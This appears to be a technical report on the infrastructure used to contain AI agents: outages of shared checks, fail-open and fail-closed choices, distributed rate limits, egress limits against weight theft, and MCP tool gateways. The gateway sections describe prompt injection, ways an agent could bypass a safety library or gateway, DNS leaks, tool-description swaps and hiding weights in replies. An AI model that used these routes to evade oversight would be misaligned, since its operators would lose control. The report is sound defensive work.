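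The 13 percent figure comes from tasks designed to make agents collide, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents interfere with each other. With more than two agents, running them one at a time would probably slow them down more than it did here. CoAgent also relies on the agent's own judgement, and the agent misjudged a notification in five of a hundred trials. That reliance is tolerable when a provider is coordinating agents it trusts, but it makes CoAgent a poor way to control an agent the provider doesn't trust.

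CoAgent refuses calls that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every agent earlier in the order has finished. *Cordon* (2026) delays irreversible effects until it can validate the whole task. *Atomix* (2026) also delays them, but lets some reversible effects happen immediately and tries to compensate for them if the task fails. Serialising only the irreversible calls seems the best compromise, although a payment may then wait minutes for a task that looks unrelated to finish.

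The order can cover only what the software observes. S-Bus, another coordination system, uses agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they have read. According to Lyu and colleagues, it could not observe 74 percent of the reads in its coding tests.

### What a shared check does to availability

If every request needs both a checker and a model, the service works only when both do. Suppose each is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently. The service is then available about 99.8 percent of the time ($0.999 \times 0.999$), and expected downtime rises from about 8.8 hours a year to 17.5. With ten such components in series, it would be about 87 hours.

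Running two copies of the checker, either of which is sufficient, would cut downtime to about 30 seconds a year if they failed independently, because the chance that both are down would be $0.001^2$. In practice, copies often share a fault. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a British data centre lost outside power on 20 October 2026 while one of its two feeds was disconnected for repair. Two controllers could start the generators, one as a standby for the other, but both ran the same faulty logic and read the same sensors. The sensors were upstream of the open breaker and still detected voltage, so neither controller started the generators.

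The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. It spread to parts of the region that had kept their power because work moved there all at once and used up the spare capacity, and because some control-plane functions still depended on machines in the building that had lost power.

### Three outages of shared checks

Service Control, the central software that checks each request to Google Cloud's APIs for authorisation, policy and quota, failed worldwide on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control, which it released region by region. No policy used the new code during that rollout, so the rollout did not test it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed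 in every region, restarted and crashed again.

The engineers had a "red button" to switch off the faulty part. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it after 40. Most regions then recovered. In us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all had to read, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

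Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, also had an outage that day. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, trace it to Workers KV, a store that other Cloudflare products use for configuration and login data. Cloudflare had designed the store to run independently at every location, but it relied on a central database for the authoritative copy. Part of that database ran on an outside cloud provider, which failed. Cloudflare didn't name the provider, but its own outage began three minutes after Google's.

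On 18 November, Cloudflare failed again, this time because of a check that distinguishes bots from people. A change to database permissions had put duplicate rows into a file that the check reads (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's fixed limit of 200. The check crashed, and the proxy that carries customers' traffic returned errors. The database generated a new file every five minutes, and only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

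| Outage | Duration | AI services affected | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June 2025 | About 3 hours, but 7.5 for Vertex AI Online Prediction | Vertex Gemini API, Vertex AI Search, Dialogflow, Agent Assist | Make the check fail open, and spread policy data gradually |
| Cloudflare, 12 June 2025 | 2 hours 28 minutes | All Workers AI inference; up to 97 percent of AI Gateway requests | End the dependence on any single storage provider |
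| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes for most traffic, 5 hours 46 minutes for everything | None named by Cloudflare | Fall back on the last good file, then fail open |

The durations and the list of services for Google come from Google's updates, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*, a secondary account, names ChatGPT among the services that went down in the November outage.

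### Open or closed

Failing open makes sense when the check protects something less valuable than the service. A quota check mainly protects fairness and revenue, and Google's customers would surely have preferred losing quota checks for 40 minutes to losing the APIs. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, calls Google's decision to fail open wise for a system that is a single point of failure.

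The argument for failing closed is that some checks, if they failed open, could let through the very request they exist to stop. Cloudflare's Gateway, which applies companies' own security rules to their traffic, fails closed so that no traffic can bypass those rules. Hartman and Desai also give an example of the risk of failing open. During the June outage, Cloudflare deliberately switched off part of Turnstile, its test for human visitors, so that people could still reach websites. While that part was off, an attacker could have reused the same proof of being human.

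Suppose the checker that receives 180 requests a second is down for 40 minutes. The system either fails open and runs 432,000 requests unchecked, or fails closed and refuses them. If it fails closed and every caller waits and tries again, the backlog takes six hours to clear after the repair, because the checker has spare capacity for only 20 requests a second. A provider that fails closed therefore needs much more capacity than its normal traffic requires, or callers that give up or spread out their retries.

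By spring 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a third option, which it calls "fail stale". Its systems keep using the last configuration that worked, and fail open or closed only if they have none. This suits rules that change slowly. It doesn't suit a list of stopped agents, because an old copy of the list lets through any agent stopped since. (A lease, which is permission to run that expires unless renewed, limits how long such a copy stays valid.)

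The effect of failing open also depends on the systems downstream. In November, Cloudflare's older proxy kept passing traffic when the bot check broke, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked likely bots turned away large numbers of real people. A system that has failed open can also deteriorate. Pingoru (2025) reproduces a Google report on a network that lost contact with its controller on 18 July 2025 and at first kept running with no effect on customers. Eleven minutes after engineers identified the cause, the network's layout changed, traffic took poor routes, and packets were lost.

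A provider can choose whether each check fails open or closed. For an AI service, it seems reasonable to let a quota check fail open and bill for the usage later, while the checks on identity, stop orders and irreversible tool calls fail closed.

The remedies for these outages partly conflict with what an emergency stop requires. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the common factor in the November outage and a shorter one in December was the company's ability to change settings on its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare now releases most such changes in stages, and Google promised to do the same with policy data. But a stop order for a dangerous model has to go everywhere at once. The safest solution is probably a separate fast channel that accepts only stop orders in a fixed format and that engineers can test often. All other changes would go through the slow channel.

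That channel can't depend on the systems it may have to stop. In June, Cloudflare's emergency override for disconnecting its WARP client was unavailable because it needed Workers KV. In November, its own security checks kept engineers from the tools needed for the repair. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

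## How are rate limits enforced when many machines share one limit?

Machines that share one rate limit can check every request against a central counter, or each can hold part of the allowance and decide alone. A central counter is exact, but it adds a network trip to every request. Machines that decide alone answer faster, but together they may admit more than the limit allows or leave part of the allowance unused. Both methods often use the token bucket algorithm.

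### The token bucket and its bound

A token bucket is a balance that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum and pays for each request. (Its "tokens" are units of allowance, not text.) Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, gives a version that stores two numbers for each user: the balance and the time of the last refill. When a request arrives, the program takes three steps:

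1. It multiplies the time since the last refill by the refill rate $r$ and adds the result to the balance.
2. If the balance now exceeds the capacity $B$, it cuts the balance to $B$.
3. If the balance covers the cost of the request, it subtracts the cost and admits the request. Otherwise it refuses the request and charges nothing.

In any period of length $T$, at most $B + rT$ units can pass. The balance at the start of the period is at most $B$, because step 2 caps it. Refills during the period add at most $rT$. Step 3 never takes the balance below zero, so the program can't charge more than the opening balance plus the refills:

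$$\text{charged} = \text{opening balance} + \text{refills} - \text{closing balance} \le B + rT$$

A user reaches the bound by starting with a full bucket, spending $B$ at once and then spending each new unit as it arrives.

A bucket can admit more requests than the advertised rate. If a provider advertises 1,000 requests a minute and sets both the capacity and the refill per minute to 1,000, a user with a full bucket can send 2,000 requests in the next minute. To limit the user to 1,000 requests in any minute, the provider must make the capacity and one minute's refill add up to 1,000, for example with a capacity of 100 and a refill of 15 a second.

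The main alternatives count requests in a window of time. A fixed window resets its count to zero at the start of each minute, so a user limited to 1,000 requests a minute can send 1,000 in the last second of one minute and another 1,000 in the first second of the next. A sliding window prevents this by storing the time of every recent request and counting those in the past 60 seconds.

| Method, for 1,000 requests a minute | Most in any 2 seconds | Most in any 60 seconds | Sustained rate per minute |
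|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sliding window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bucket with capacity 1,000 | 1,033 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Bucket with capacity 100, refill of 900 a minute | 130 | 1,000 | 900 |

Guan prefers the sliding window for its precision, but it needs more memory. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, storing the request times takes 800 MB, while token buckets take 16 MB. The small bucket in the last row enforces the same limit over any minute as the sliding window and spreads the load more evenly, but it refuses large bursts even from customers who are within their limit for the minute.

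Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company's API uses token buckets and warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* has a similar warning. In token-bucket terms, both companies may set the bucket's capacity far below the number of tokens added each minute.

### Why AI services also count text

A limit on requests alone would count a ten-word question the same as a request to summarise a book, although the book takes far more GPU time. AI services therefore limit text tokens as well, usually with separate limits for input and output. For some models, they limit only tokens. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* lists no request limit for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at that endpoint.

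The table gives some published limits. The Anthropic limits are from December 2026. The limits for Databricks, a data company that resells access to models, are from March 2026 and come from Microsoft's *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*.

| Service and model | Requests | Input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, lowest standard limits | 4,000 a minute | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
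| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, highest standard limits | 13,000 a minute | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2, lowest standard limits | 4,000 a minute | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Databricks, Claude Opus 4.6 | None listed | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Databricks, Llama 3.3 70B | 2,400 an hour | 200,000 | 10,000 |

A customer in the first row who used all 4,000 requests could average only 100 output tokens per request. An agent that writes code usually produces longer replies, so it would reach the token limit first. OpenAI's *Rate limits* refers customers to their account page for each model's figures, but it gives monthly usage limits, from $100 for new customers to $200,000 on the highest tier.

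Anthropic doesn't count input that it retrieves from a cache toward its rate limits. If 80 percent of a customer's input is cached, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so most of its input may be cached, and the limit is then a poor measure of how much text the model has read.

### Charging for a reply of unknown length

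A gateway can measure a prompt on arrival, but the length of the reply isn't known until it ends. One solution uses the maximum reply length set in the request, often in a field called `max_tokens`. The gateway counts this maximum against the limit at the start and restores the unused part at the end. In Microsoft's example, a request reserves 500 output tokens, the reply uses 350, and the service restores the other 150.

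Reserving the maximum prevents simultaneous requests from overspending, because each one has already paid for its longest possible reply. But it also ties up allowance. A customer with 400,000 output tokens left can start only 12 requests that reserve 32,000 each, even if every reply turns out to be 1,000 tokens long. OpenAI, which charges whichever is larger of the stated maximum and an estimate from the length of the request, advises customers to set the maximum close to the length they expect. (Refunds also loosen the bound a little, since credit from an old request can pay for a new one on top of $B + rT$.)

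A reservation guarantees the limit only if it is at least as large as the quota the request ends up using. On Amazon Bedrock it can be smaller. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, each output token from a Claude model uses 5, 10 or 15 units of quota, depending on the version, but the reservation counts only one unit for each token of the maximum output length. In one example, where each output token uses 5 units, a request reserves 5,250 units and ends up using 9,000. Two such requests arriving together would fit into a remaining quota of 10,500 and use 18,000. AWS adjusts the count while the reply is being generated, which helps with later requests. To guarantee the limit, it would have to count 5 units per output token from the start and reserve 10,250 units for each request.

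A provider can also count output as the model produces it. Anthropic does this and ignores the stated maximum, so it doesn't set aside allowance that goes unused. But many long replies may already be running when the balance reaches zero. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a second Bedrock endpoint that counts output the same way and ends the reply when the quota runs out. Customers won't like half an answer, but cutting replies off is the stronger rule for a safety limit because it applies to replies already in progress.

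### One limit and twenty gateways

Suppose a customer may send 1,000 requests a minute, and the provider runs 20 gateways.

With a central counter, every gateway calls one service before it admits a request. Envoy's *Global rate limiting* describes this setup for Envoy, a widely used open-source gateway program. The standard version of the central service keeps its counts in Redis, a database that holds its data in memory, and Envoy AI Gateway also uses Redis to count text tokens. The count is exact as long as Redis checks and updates it in one step, which Guan ensures with a short script that runs inside the database. But Guan also spreads the data over several Redis servers and chooses to keep admitting requests when they lose contact with each other, so the count can be out of date during a network fault.

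Databricks used a design like this until its traffic grew too large for the design, according to ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*, which draws on the company's public accounts. Each check took two network trips, one to the rate-limit service and one to Redis, and on one cloud the slowest 1 percent of trips took at least 10 to 20 milliseconds. Databricks also had only one copy of Redis, so the limiter would have stopped working if that copy failed.

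The extra trip adds little delay to a long reply from a language model. Two trips of 20 milliseconds each add 0.4 percent to a 10-second reply. Dependence on one service is the more serious problem, as the Google outage of June 2025 showed.

In the opposite design, the gateways don't coordinate, and each allows requests up to the full limit. This adds no delay, but here it would admit up to 20,000 requests. The provider can instead give each gateway a fixed share of 50. The total then stays within 1,000, but a customer whose traffic all arrives at one gateway gets only 50. In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007) faced the same choice between exceeding a limit and leaving part of it unused when limiting one service's network traffic across many sites.

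A compromise is to hand out the allowance in slices. A central service holds the minute's allowance of 1,000 requests. Each gateway takes 25 at a time, admits that many requests without contacting the service, and then takes another 25. Since there are only 40 slices, the gateways together can never admit more than 1,000 requests, and 40 calls to the service replace 1,000.

Handing out the limit in slices can leave part of it unused. If 20 gateways each draw a slice of 25 requests before any traffic arrives, they hold 500 requests between them and another 500 remain at the centre. If all the traffic then comes to one gateway, it can admit its own 25 requests and draw the 500 left at the centre, but it will refuse the 526th request while the other 19 gateways still hold 475.

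Smaller slices strand fewer requests but need more calls. With $n$ gateways, a limit of $L$ and slices of $s$, the gateways make up to $L/s$ calls and strand up to $ns$ requests. The product of these two maximums is always $nL$, so halving one doubles the other. With 20 gateways and a limit of 1,000, slices of 5 would strand at most 100 requests but take up to 200 calls.

Slices also have to expire. If the gateways could carry 500 unused requests into the next minute, the customer could send 1,500 in it. Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)*, which was still unfinished in October 2025, describes a service that gives each gateway an allowance with an expiry time, collects reports of its load, and moves allowance to the busy gateways. If an allowance expires while the service is unreachable, the gateway either keeps using it or falls back on a preset rule. In the example configuration,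 a gateway that has not yet received an allowance is set to admit all production traffic, so restarting a gateway would briefly remove its limit.

Databricks considered drawing allowance in advance and rejected it because of awkward cases at start-up, at expiry and when a slice runs out. Its limiter instead admits requests by default and counts them afterwards. According to ByteByteGo, each client (here a gateway or another program that admits requests) reports its counts about every 100 milliseconds, and the central service replies with a list of customers to refuse, for how long, and in what proportion. If the estimated demand $D$ is above the limit $L$, the share to refuse is

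$$\frac{D-L}{D}$$

If demand is 1,250 and the limit is 1,000, 20 percent of the demand is over the limit. Databricks later moved to token buckets whose balance can go below zero, so a customer who has used too much has to wait until refills make up the shortfall. The slowest checks became about ten times faster. The company aimed to keep the excess to about 5 percent of the limit, which its systems could tolerate.

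The same fraction appears in one of the algorithms that Raghavan and colleagues designed, in which each limiter sends its estimates of demand to a few others chosen at random, with no central counter. Another of their algorithms kept traffic close to a limit of 50 megabits a second across as many as 490 limiters, each of which used only 23 kilobits a second for coordination. That result may not apply to AI requests, because the algorithm relies on senders slowing down when the network drops their data, and an agent's software may retry instead. Their general conclusion still applies, which is that a distributed limiter can't be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because information about a change takes time to reach the other machines.

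If the customer suddenly sends 50,000 requests a second, spread evenly over the gateways, 5,000 pass in the first 100 milliseconds, which is five times the limit for the whole minute. Databricks added a local limit at each client to catch obvious spikes, but a local limit of 1,000 wouldn't catch this one, because each gateway would have received only 250 requests.

| Design | Most admitted in one minute's budget | Calls to the centre per minute | Allowance it can strand |
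|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | 1,000 | One per request | None |
| Full limit at each gateway | 20,000 | None | None |
| Fixed share of 50 each | 1,000 | None | 950 |
| Slices of 25 | 1,000 | 40 | 500 |
| Reports every 100 milliseconds | No fixed maximum | 12,000 | None |

Although the 12,000 reports outnumber the 1,000 requests, each report covers every customer at its gateway. For a provider with thousands of customers, reporting therefore takes far fewer messages than asking about each request.

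The choice should depend on how much harm an extra request can do. A limit that protects capacity can run 5 percent over, so delayed reports suit it. A limit of ten payments an hour needs a central counter or slices, since even one extra payment may matter. Ten payments an hour also put almost no load on a central counter.

Which services a rate limiter covers can matter as much as the algorithm it uses. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers at Uber used to set limits separately for each service, which left some smaller services with none. Uber has since moved rate limiting into the network layer that relays calls between most of its services, so services on that layer no longer need their own limiters. Uber says the layer carries hundreds of millions of requests a second.

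### What a limit leaves unbounded

A per-minute limit restricts how fast a customer can generate tokens, but not how many they generate in total. At 400,000 output tokens a minute, one customer could generate about 17 billion in 30 days. The monthly spending cap limits the total, and Anthropic pauses a customer's access when they reach it.

The limit also bounds how much an agent can do before someone intervenes. If a review takes time $D$, the bucket admits at most $B + rD$ requests before the review ends. In the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff took to end the training run of September 2026, a bucket with a capacity $B$ of 1,000 and a refill rate $r$ of 1,000 a minute would admit up to 151,000 requests. A rate limit is therefore much more useful if the review is fast.

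All these figures are for one bucket, and a user may have several. Anthropic sets separate limits for most of its current models, so a customer on the lowest standard limits who used every model in the published table at once could generate 3.4 million output tokens a minute instead of 400,000. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* describes two endpoints with separate quotas, even for the same model. To limit a customer's total use, a provider needs an additional bucket shared by all models and endpoints.

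Separate accounts are harder to limit. Someone with $k$ accounts can use up to $k(B + rT)$, and no algorithm can prevent this unless the provider knows the accounts belong together. Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits per organisation, so extra keys or staff don't add allowance, but a second organisation does. Anthropic may start new organisations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, which makes many new accounts less useful, at least until each has built up a history.

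### Agents that start other agents

An agent can often start sub-agents to work on parts of its task, and they may start more. If each agent starts $b$ others, and this continues for $d$ generations, the total number of agents is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

If an agent starts five sub-agents, and each of those starts five more, four generations of sub-agents bring the total to 781 agents. A limit of 10 requests a minute per agent would let the group send 7,810 a minute, so it does little to contain the group.

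The remedy is to count every sub-agent's requests against the account or job that started the first agent. All 781 agents then share one bucket and together can't exceed $B + rT$. A parent can also give each sub-agent part of its remaining allowance, as a central service does for gateways. Both methods require an identifier that passes from parent to sub-agent and that the agents can't change. A sub-agent that obtains a key to another account can use it to bypass the shared bucket.

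Some providers also limit how quickly usage can grow. Anthropic has a "ramp limit", which lets a customer's use of a model rise each minute by one step above its recent peak. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes, which is about fivefold in an hour. These rules are meant to protect capacity, but they would also slow a multiplying group of agents and give a monitor more time to notice it. However, Anthropic's ramp limits don't apply to batch jobs.

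Rate limits work against harms that grow with volume, such as spam, password guessing and bulk copying of data. An agent can still delete a database, publish a password or send a large payment with a single call. Limits on individual tools can be tighter than a limit on the account, but any limit above zero allows the first call, so irreversible calls need a check on what they do.

### Slowing the theft of weights

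Rate limits work well for protecting the weights of a large model because the weights are so big. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the data centre's outgoing traffic (egress) is limited to 1 MB a second, copying the weights out over the network takes at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| Egress limit | Time to send 1 terabyte |
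|---|---|
| 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours |
| 1 MB a second | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 MB a second | 116 days |

The limit has to leave room for customers' replies, but text uses little bandwidth. The invented provider with 400 replicas has 20,000 replies in progress, each growing by about 50 tokens a second. At roughly 4 bytes a token, that is 4 MB a second across the service, or 1 MB a second in each of its regions. The formatting around each token adds to this, and images or video would add far more. A text service can still run under an egress limit low enough that copying the weights would take days.

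Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits of this kind in place when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are stricter security and misuse measures for more capable models. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is copying model weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker already inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected.

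Egress limits have the same counting problem as request limits. If a data centre has 20 network exits and each counts only its own traffic and allows 1 MB a second, a thief who can use them all gets 20 MB a second, and the theft takes about 14 hours instead of 11.6 days. The exits therefore need a shared budget or fixed shares of the limit. Fixed shares are more acceptable here than for customers' requests, because the provider can plan which exits carry its traffic.

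A bandwidth limit slows copying but doesn't prevent it, so someone still has to notice the copying and stop it. The limit also does little to protect small files. At 1 MB a second, copying out a 30 GB model would take about 8 hours, but a password or a page describing a training method could be copied out at once. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building either.

Replies to customers are also outbound traffic, and the provider can't block them without closing the service. An attacker who controlled the inference servers might try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. If the attacker could use the invented provider's entire 4 MB a second, sending out a terabyte would take 2.9 days.

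*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which a trusted checker recomputes replies and tests whether the model would have produced them, allowing for small numerical differences between runs. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, and slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200. If the same factor held for the invented provider, the theft would take more than a year and a half instead of 2.9 days. The checker has to run on machines that the attacker doesn't control. The tests covered models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, so how well the method works on a much larger one is uncertain.

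## How is access to tools forced through one gateway?

A tool gateway can control an agent only if the agent has no other way to use the tools. To ensure this, operators connect the agent to a network whose only exit is the gateway and keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. Even then, the agent can do harm through the gateway if a tool can do almost anything, as a command shell can, or if the rules permit harmful inputs.

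### Where text becomes action

Many tool gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 as a common format for offering tools to agents. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and sends the agent's software each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The agent's software then sends the model's tool calls to that server.

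Before MCP, each agent framework had its own format, so tool authors had to write an adapter for each one. *Governed MCP* points out that a shared format also lets one gateway check calls from every framework. The gateway looks like an ordinary MCP server to the agent. But MCP doesn't require anyone to install a check.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which describes a gateway of the same name, identifies the tool call as the point where text becomes action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, calls the tool boundary the most important point of control. Both start from the problem that a model doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker who can plant text in a web page or a log file may be able to steer any agent that reads it (prompt injection). Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that the attacker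 already chooses the agent's tools and inputs, and requires every control to work even then.

Relying on the model to refuse is risky. Kodathala ran eight attacks five times each on 15 models, and counted a model as failing an attack if it made the dangerous tool call even once. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused four. A classifier that looks for harmful text flagged only four of the attacks, because they were ordinary-sounding requests from people who weren't authorized to make them.

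A check inside the agent's own program is also weak. *Governed MCP* lists three ways to bypass a safety library that runs there. The agent's code can leave the library out, replace one of its functions, or change its verdict to "allow" before the rest of the program reads it. None of these requires a bug in the library, because the agent runs with the same privileges as it does.

### One deletion, step by step

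Suppose a clerk asks an agent to delete a duplicate transaction from a company's ledger. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for tool gateways, uses permanent deletion of a transaction as its example of a high-risk tool. The steps below follow OpenPort, with the user check from aiAuthZ added.

1. The agent asks for the list of tools, and the gateway returns only those that the agent's key permits.
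2. The agent calls the deletion tool. The gateway identifies the agent's software by its key and the clerk by a signature on the clerk's latest message.
3. The gateway checks the rate limit. OpenPort's reference version allows 240 requests a minute for each combination of key and network address.
4. It checks that the agent has permission to delete transactions.
5. It checks the inputs. The transaction must be in a ledger that the agent may change, and the gateway looks up which company owns it instead of trusting the call.
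6. It works out what the deletion would affect and saves the call as a draft. A person approves the draft with credentials that the agent doesn't have.
7. It runs the deletion. If the agent sends the same request again after a lost connection, the gateway recognises the request's identifier and returns the earlier result.
8. It writes a log entry that links the draft, the approver and the outcome. It also logs refusals.

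Hiding a tool in step 1 doesn't protect it, because an agent might know or guess its name. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a tool that can still be called needs a check when an agent calls it.

The signature in step 2 covers the user, the session, the content of the message, the time and a random number that the gateway accepts only once. Every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. If a web page contains a claim that the ledger's owner has approved a deletion, that doesn't change whose permissions apply. The verified message also expires, so the agent loses access to its tools unless the user sends another message. This expiry suits a chat assistant but could interrupt an agent that works overnight.

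Podala Narasimha adds a safeguard for when the agent has wider permissions than the user. The gateway obtains a restricted token that names both the agent and the user, and the tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. A clerk, for example, can't use the agent to delete records that the clerk isn't allowed to delete.

The designs differ on when to count a call against the rate limit. OpenPort counts it before checking permission, which limits how fast someone with a stolen key can probe for weaknesses. aiAuthZ counts only the calls it allows, so an attacker can't use up a team's allowance with refused calls. A gateway could do both, with a loose limit on all calls and a tighter one on permitted calls.

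Approval takes time, and something may change while the draft is waiting. OpenPort can tie the approval to the exact call with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes:

$$h = H(t, x, I(t,x))$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $x$ its inputs and $I(t,x)$ the predicted impact. An approval to delete one transaction then can't authorise deleting another. An optional second hash covers the current state of the record. If someone edits the transaction after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses to delete it.

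A tool gateway can also hold a call for much longer than llm-d's queue can hold a request. *Mandato* (2026), another gateway design, sets the call aside so that the connection needn't stay open while a person decides. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a system that saves a held call to storage so that it survives a restart.

People approve requests carelessly if they have to approve too many. OpenPort creates no draft for a call that fails the permission or rate check, which keeps those calls out of the reviewers' queue. Podala Narasimha lets agents read data and propose changes without approval, since a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. Direct changes to live systems need approval, and the design forbids agents from deleting anything in those systems.

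### Closing the way around

Kodathala tested the gateway with two agent runtimes (programs that run an agent's loop) and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, so the gateway never received a call.

The simplest remedy is a program that reads the runtime's configuration and reports an error if such tools are on. Kodathala recommends running it routinely, because someone may switch a tool back on after the first check. The program covers common runtimes and detects only what their configuration files show.

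A stronger remedy is to restrict the agent's outbound network traffic. In aiAuthZ's version, the agent has no access to the host machine's files and runs on an internal network that connects only to the gateway, so a built-in web tool can still run but can't reach the web.

In the Kubernetes design, the agent can connect only to the gateway, the model and the service that looks up domain names. It can't reach the Kubernetes API server, which makes changes to the cluster, but the tool servers behind the gateway can. Two of the agent's connections could leak data. The example configuration allows look-ups of any name, so an attacker who runs a name server could receive data encoded in the names the agent looks up. An operator should restrict look-ups to the names the agent needs. The leak through the model connection is harder to close, because the model's provider receives everything the agent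 sends to the model.

The operator can also enforce use of the gateway at the tool servers. In *Mandato*, these servers accept connections only from a program that can prove it is the gateway, so they refuse an agent that reaches them by another route.

Kodathala considers a credential broker the strongest remedy for agents bypassing the gateway. The credentials stay on the gateway, and the agent's calls contain placeholders for them. The gateway replaces a placeholder with the real credential only after it has authorised the call. An agent that calls the payment system directly therefore has no valid credential to use.

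A broker can't protect anything that works without a password, such as a public web form or an internal service that trusts every machine on its network. Restricting outbound traffic covers most of these cases, so the two remedies work best together. The broker also puts many keys in one place, and Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the gateway's machine defeats the design.

Podala Narasimha therefore adds a second check at the API server, which refuses certain changes even if the agent has bypassed the gateway with a stolen token. The example rule forbids agents to delete a running service or reduce it to zero copies. It covers only identities in the agents' part of the cluster, so it would block these changes when made with a stolen agent token but not when made through a tool server, whose identity is elsewhere. The architecture calls for rules that cover both, so an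 operator who copies the example needs to extend it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise keeps the tool's own permission checks behind the gateway.

Some frameworks wrap each tool in code that does the checking instead of using a separate gateway. If a programmer forgets one wrapper, that tool runs unchecked and nothing signals the mistake. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) recommends enforcement by the operating system wherever possible, because the system then blocks the unwrapped tool's network traffic too.

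A gateway may also miss parts of MCP itself. Besides running tools, MCP servers can supply files and prompt templates, and can request text from the agent's model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* says that these functions and streamed responses need separate checks. Attackers can also use tool descriptions, because the model reads them. A server might get a harmless tool approved and later add malicious instructions to the tool's description. In the Kubernetes design, the gateway stores a hash of each approved description and quarantines the server if the description changes.

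### Speed and accuracy

Checks that follow fixed rules take almost no time. The table gives the average times in *Governed MCP*, measured on a desktop computer.

| Check | Time per call |
|---|---|
| Form of the call | 0.10 microseconds |
| Trust level of the agent | 1.15 microseconds |
| Rate limit (a token bucket) | 0.02 microseconds |
| Search for known attack phrases | 7.50 microseconds |
| Fixed policy rules | 1.83 microseconds |
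| Log entry | 0.73 microseconds |
| Judgement by a language model | 358,000 microseconds |

These figures come from the July 2026 revision. The April 2026 version gave 65.3 microseconds for the simple checks, but its author had kept no record of the measurement, and the parts didn't add up to the total.

The model's judgement takes 358 milliseconds, about 32,000 times as long as everything else combined. The gateway makes these judgements one at a time, so it can handle at most about 2.8 calls a second. By the queueing formula given earlier, calls arriving at 2 a second would take 1.25 seconds each on average. The actual time may be longer, because the 358 milliseconds come from a test outside the experimental operating system. Inside it, judgements on a different set of prompts took 2.6 seconds on average.

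The slow check catches most of the dangerous calls that the gateway blocks. On 101 test calls, 37 of them dangerous, the full gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls, but only 10 without the slow check's model. The published scores imply that it wrongly blocked 9 harmless calls in both cases, so the model didn't add to the wrongful refusals. The search for attack phrases, the slowest of the simple checks, didn't help in this test, since the gateway blocked 31 dangerous calls without it.

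aiAuthZ uses only fixed rules, and each decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds. It blocked every dangerous call that the 15 models made in the eight attacks. This result was nearly certain in advance, because the policy barred the attacker's role from the tools that the attacks needed, as Kodathala admits. A comparison on nine reconstructed incidents is more informative. Rules about inputs alone stopped four of them. In the other five, an impostor used a tool in a way that would have been legitimate for the owner, and only the check on the user's identity could tell them apart.

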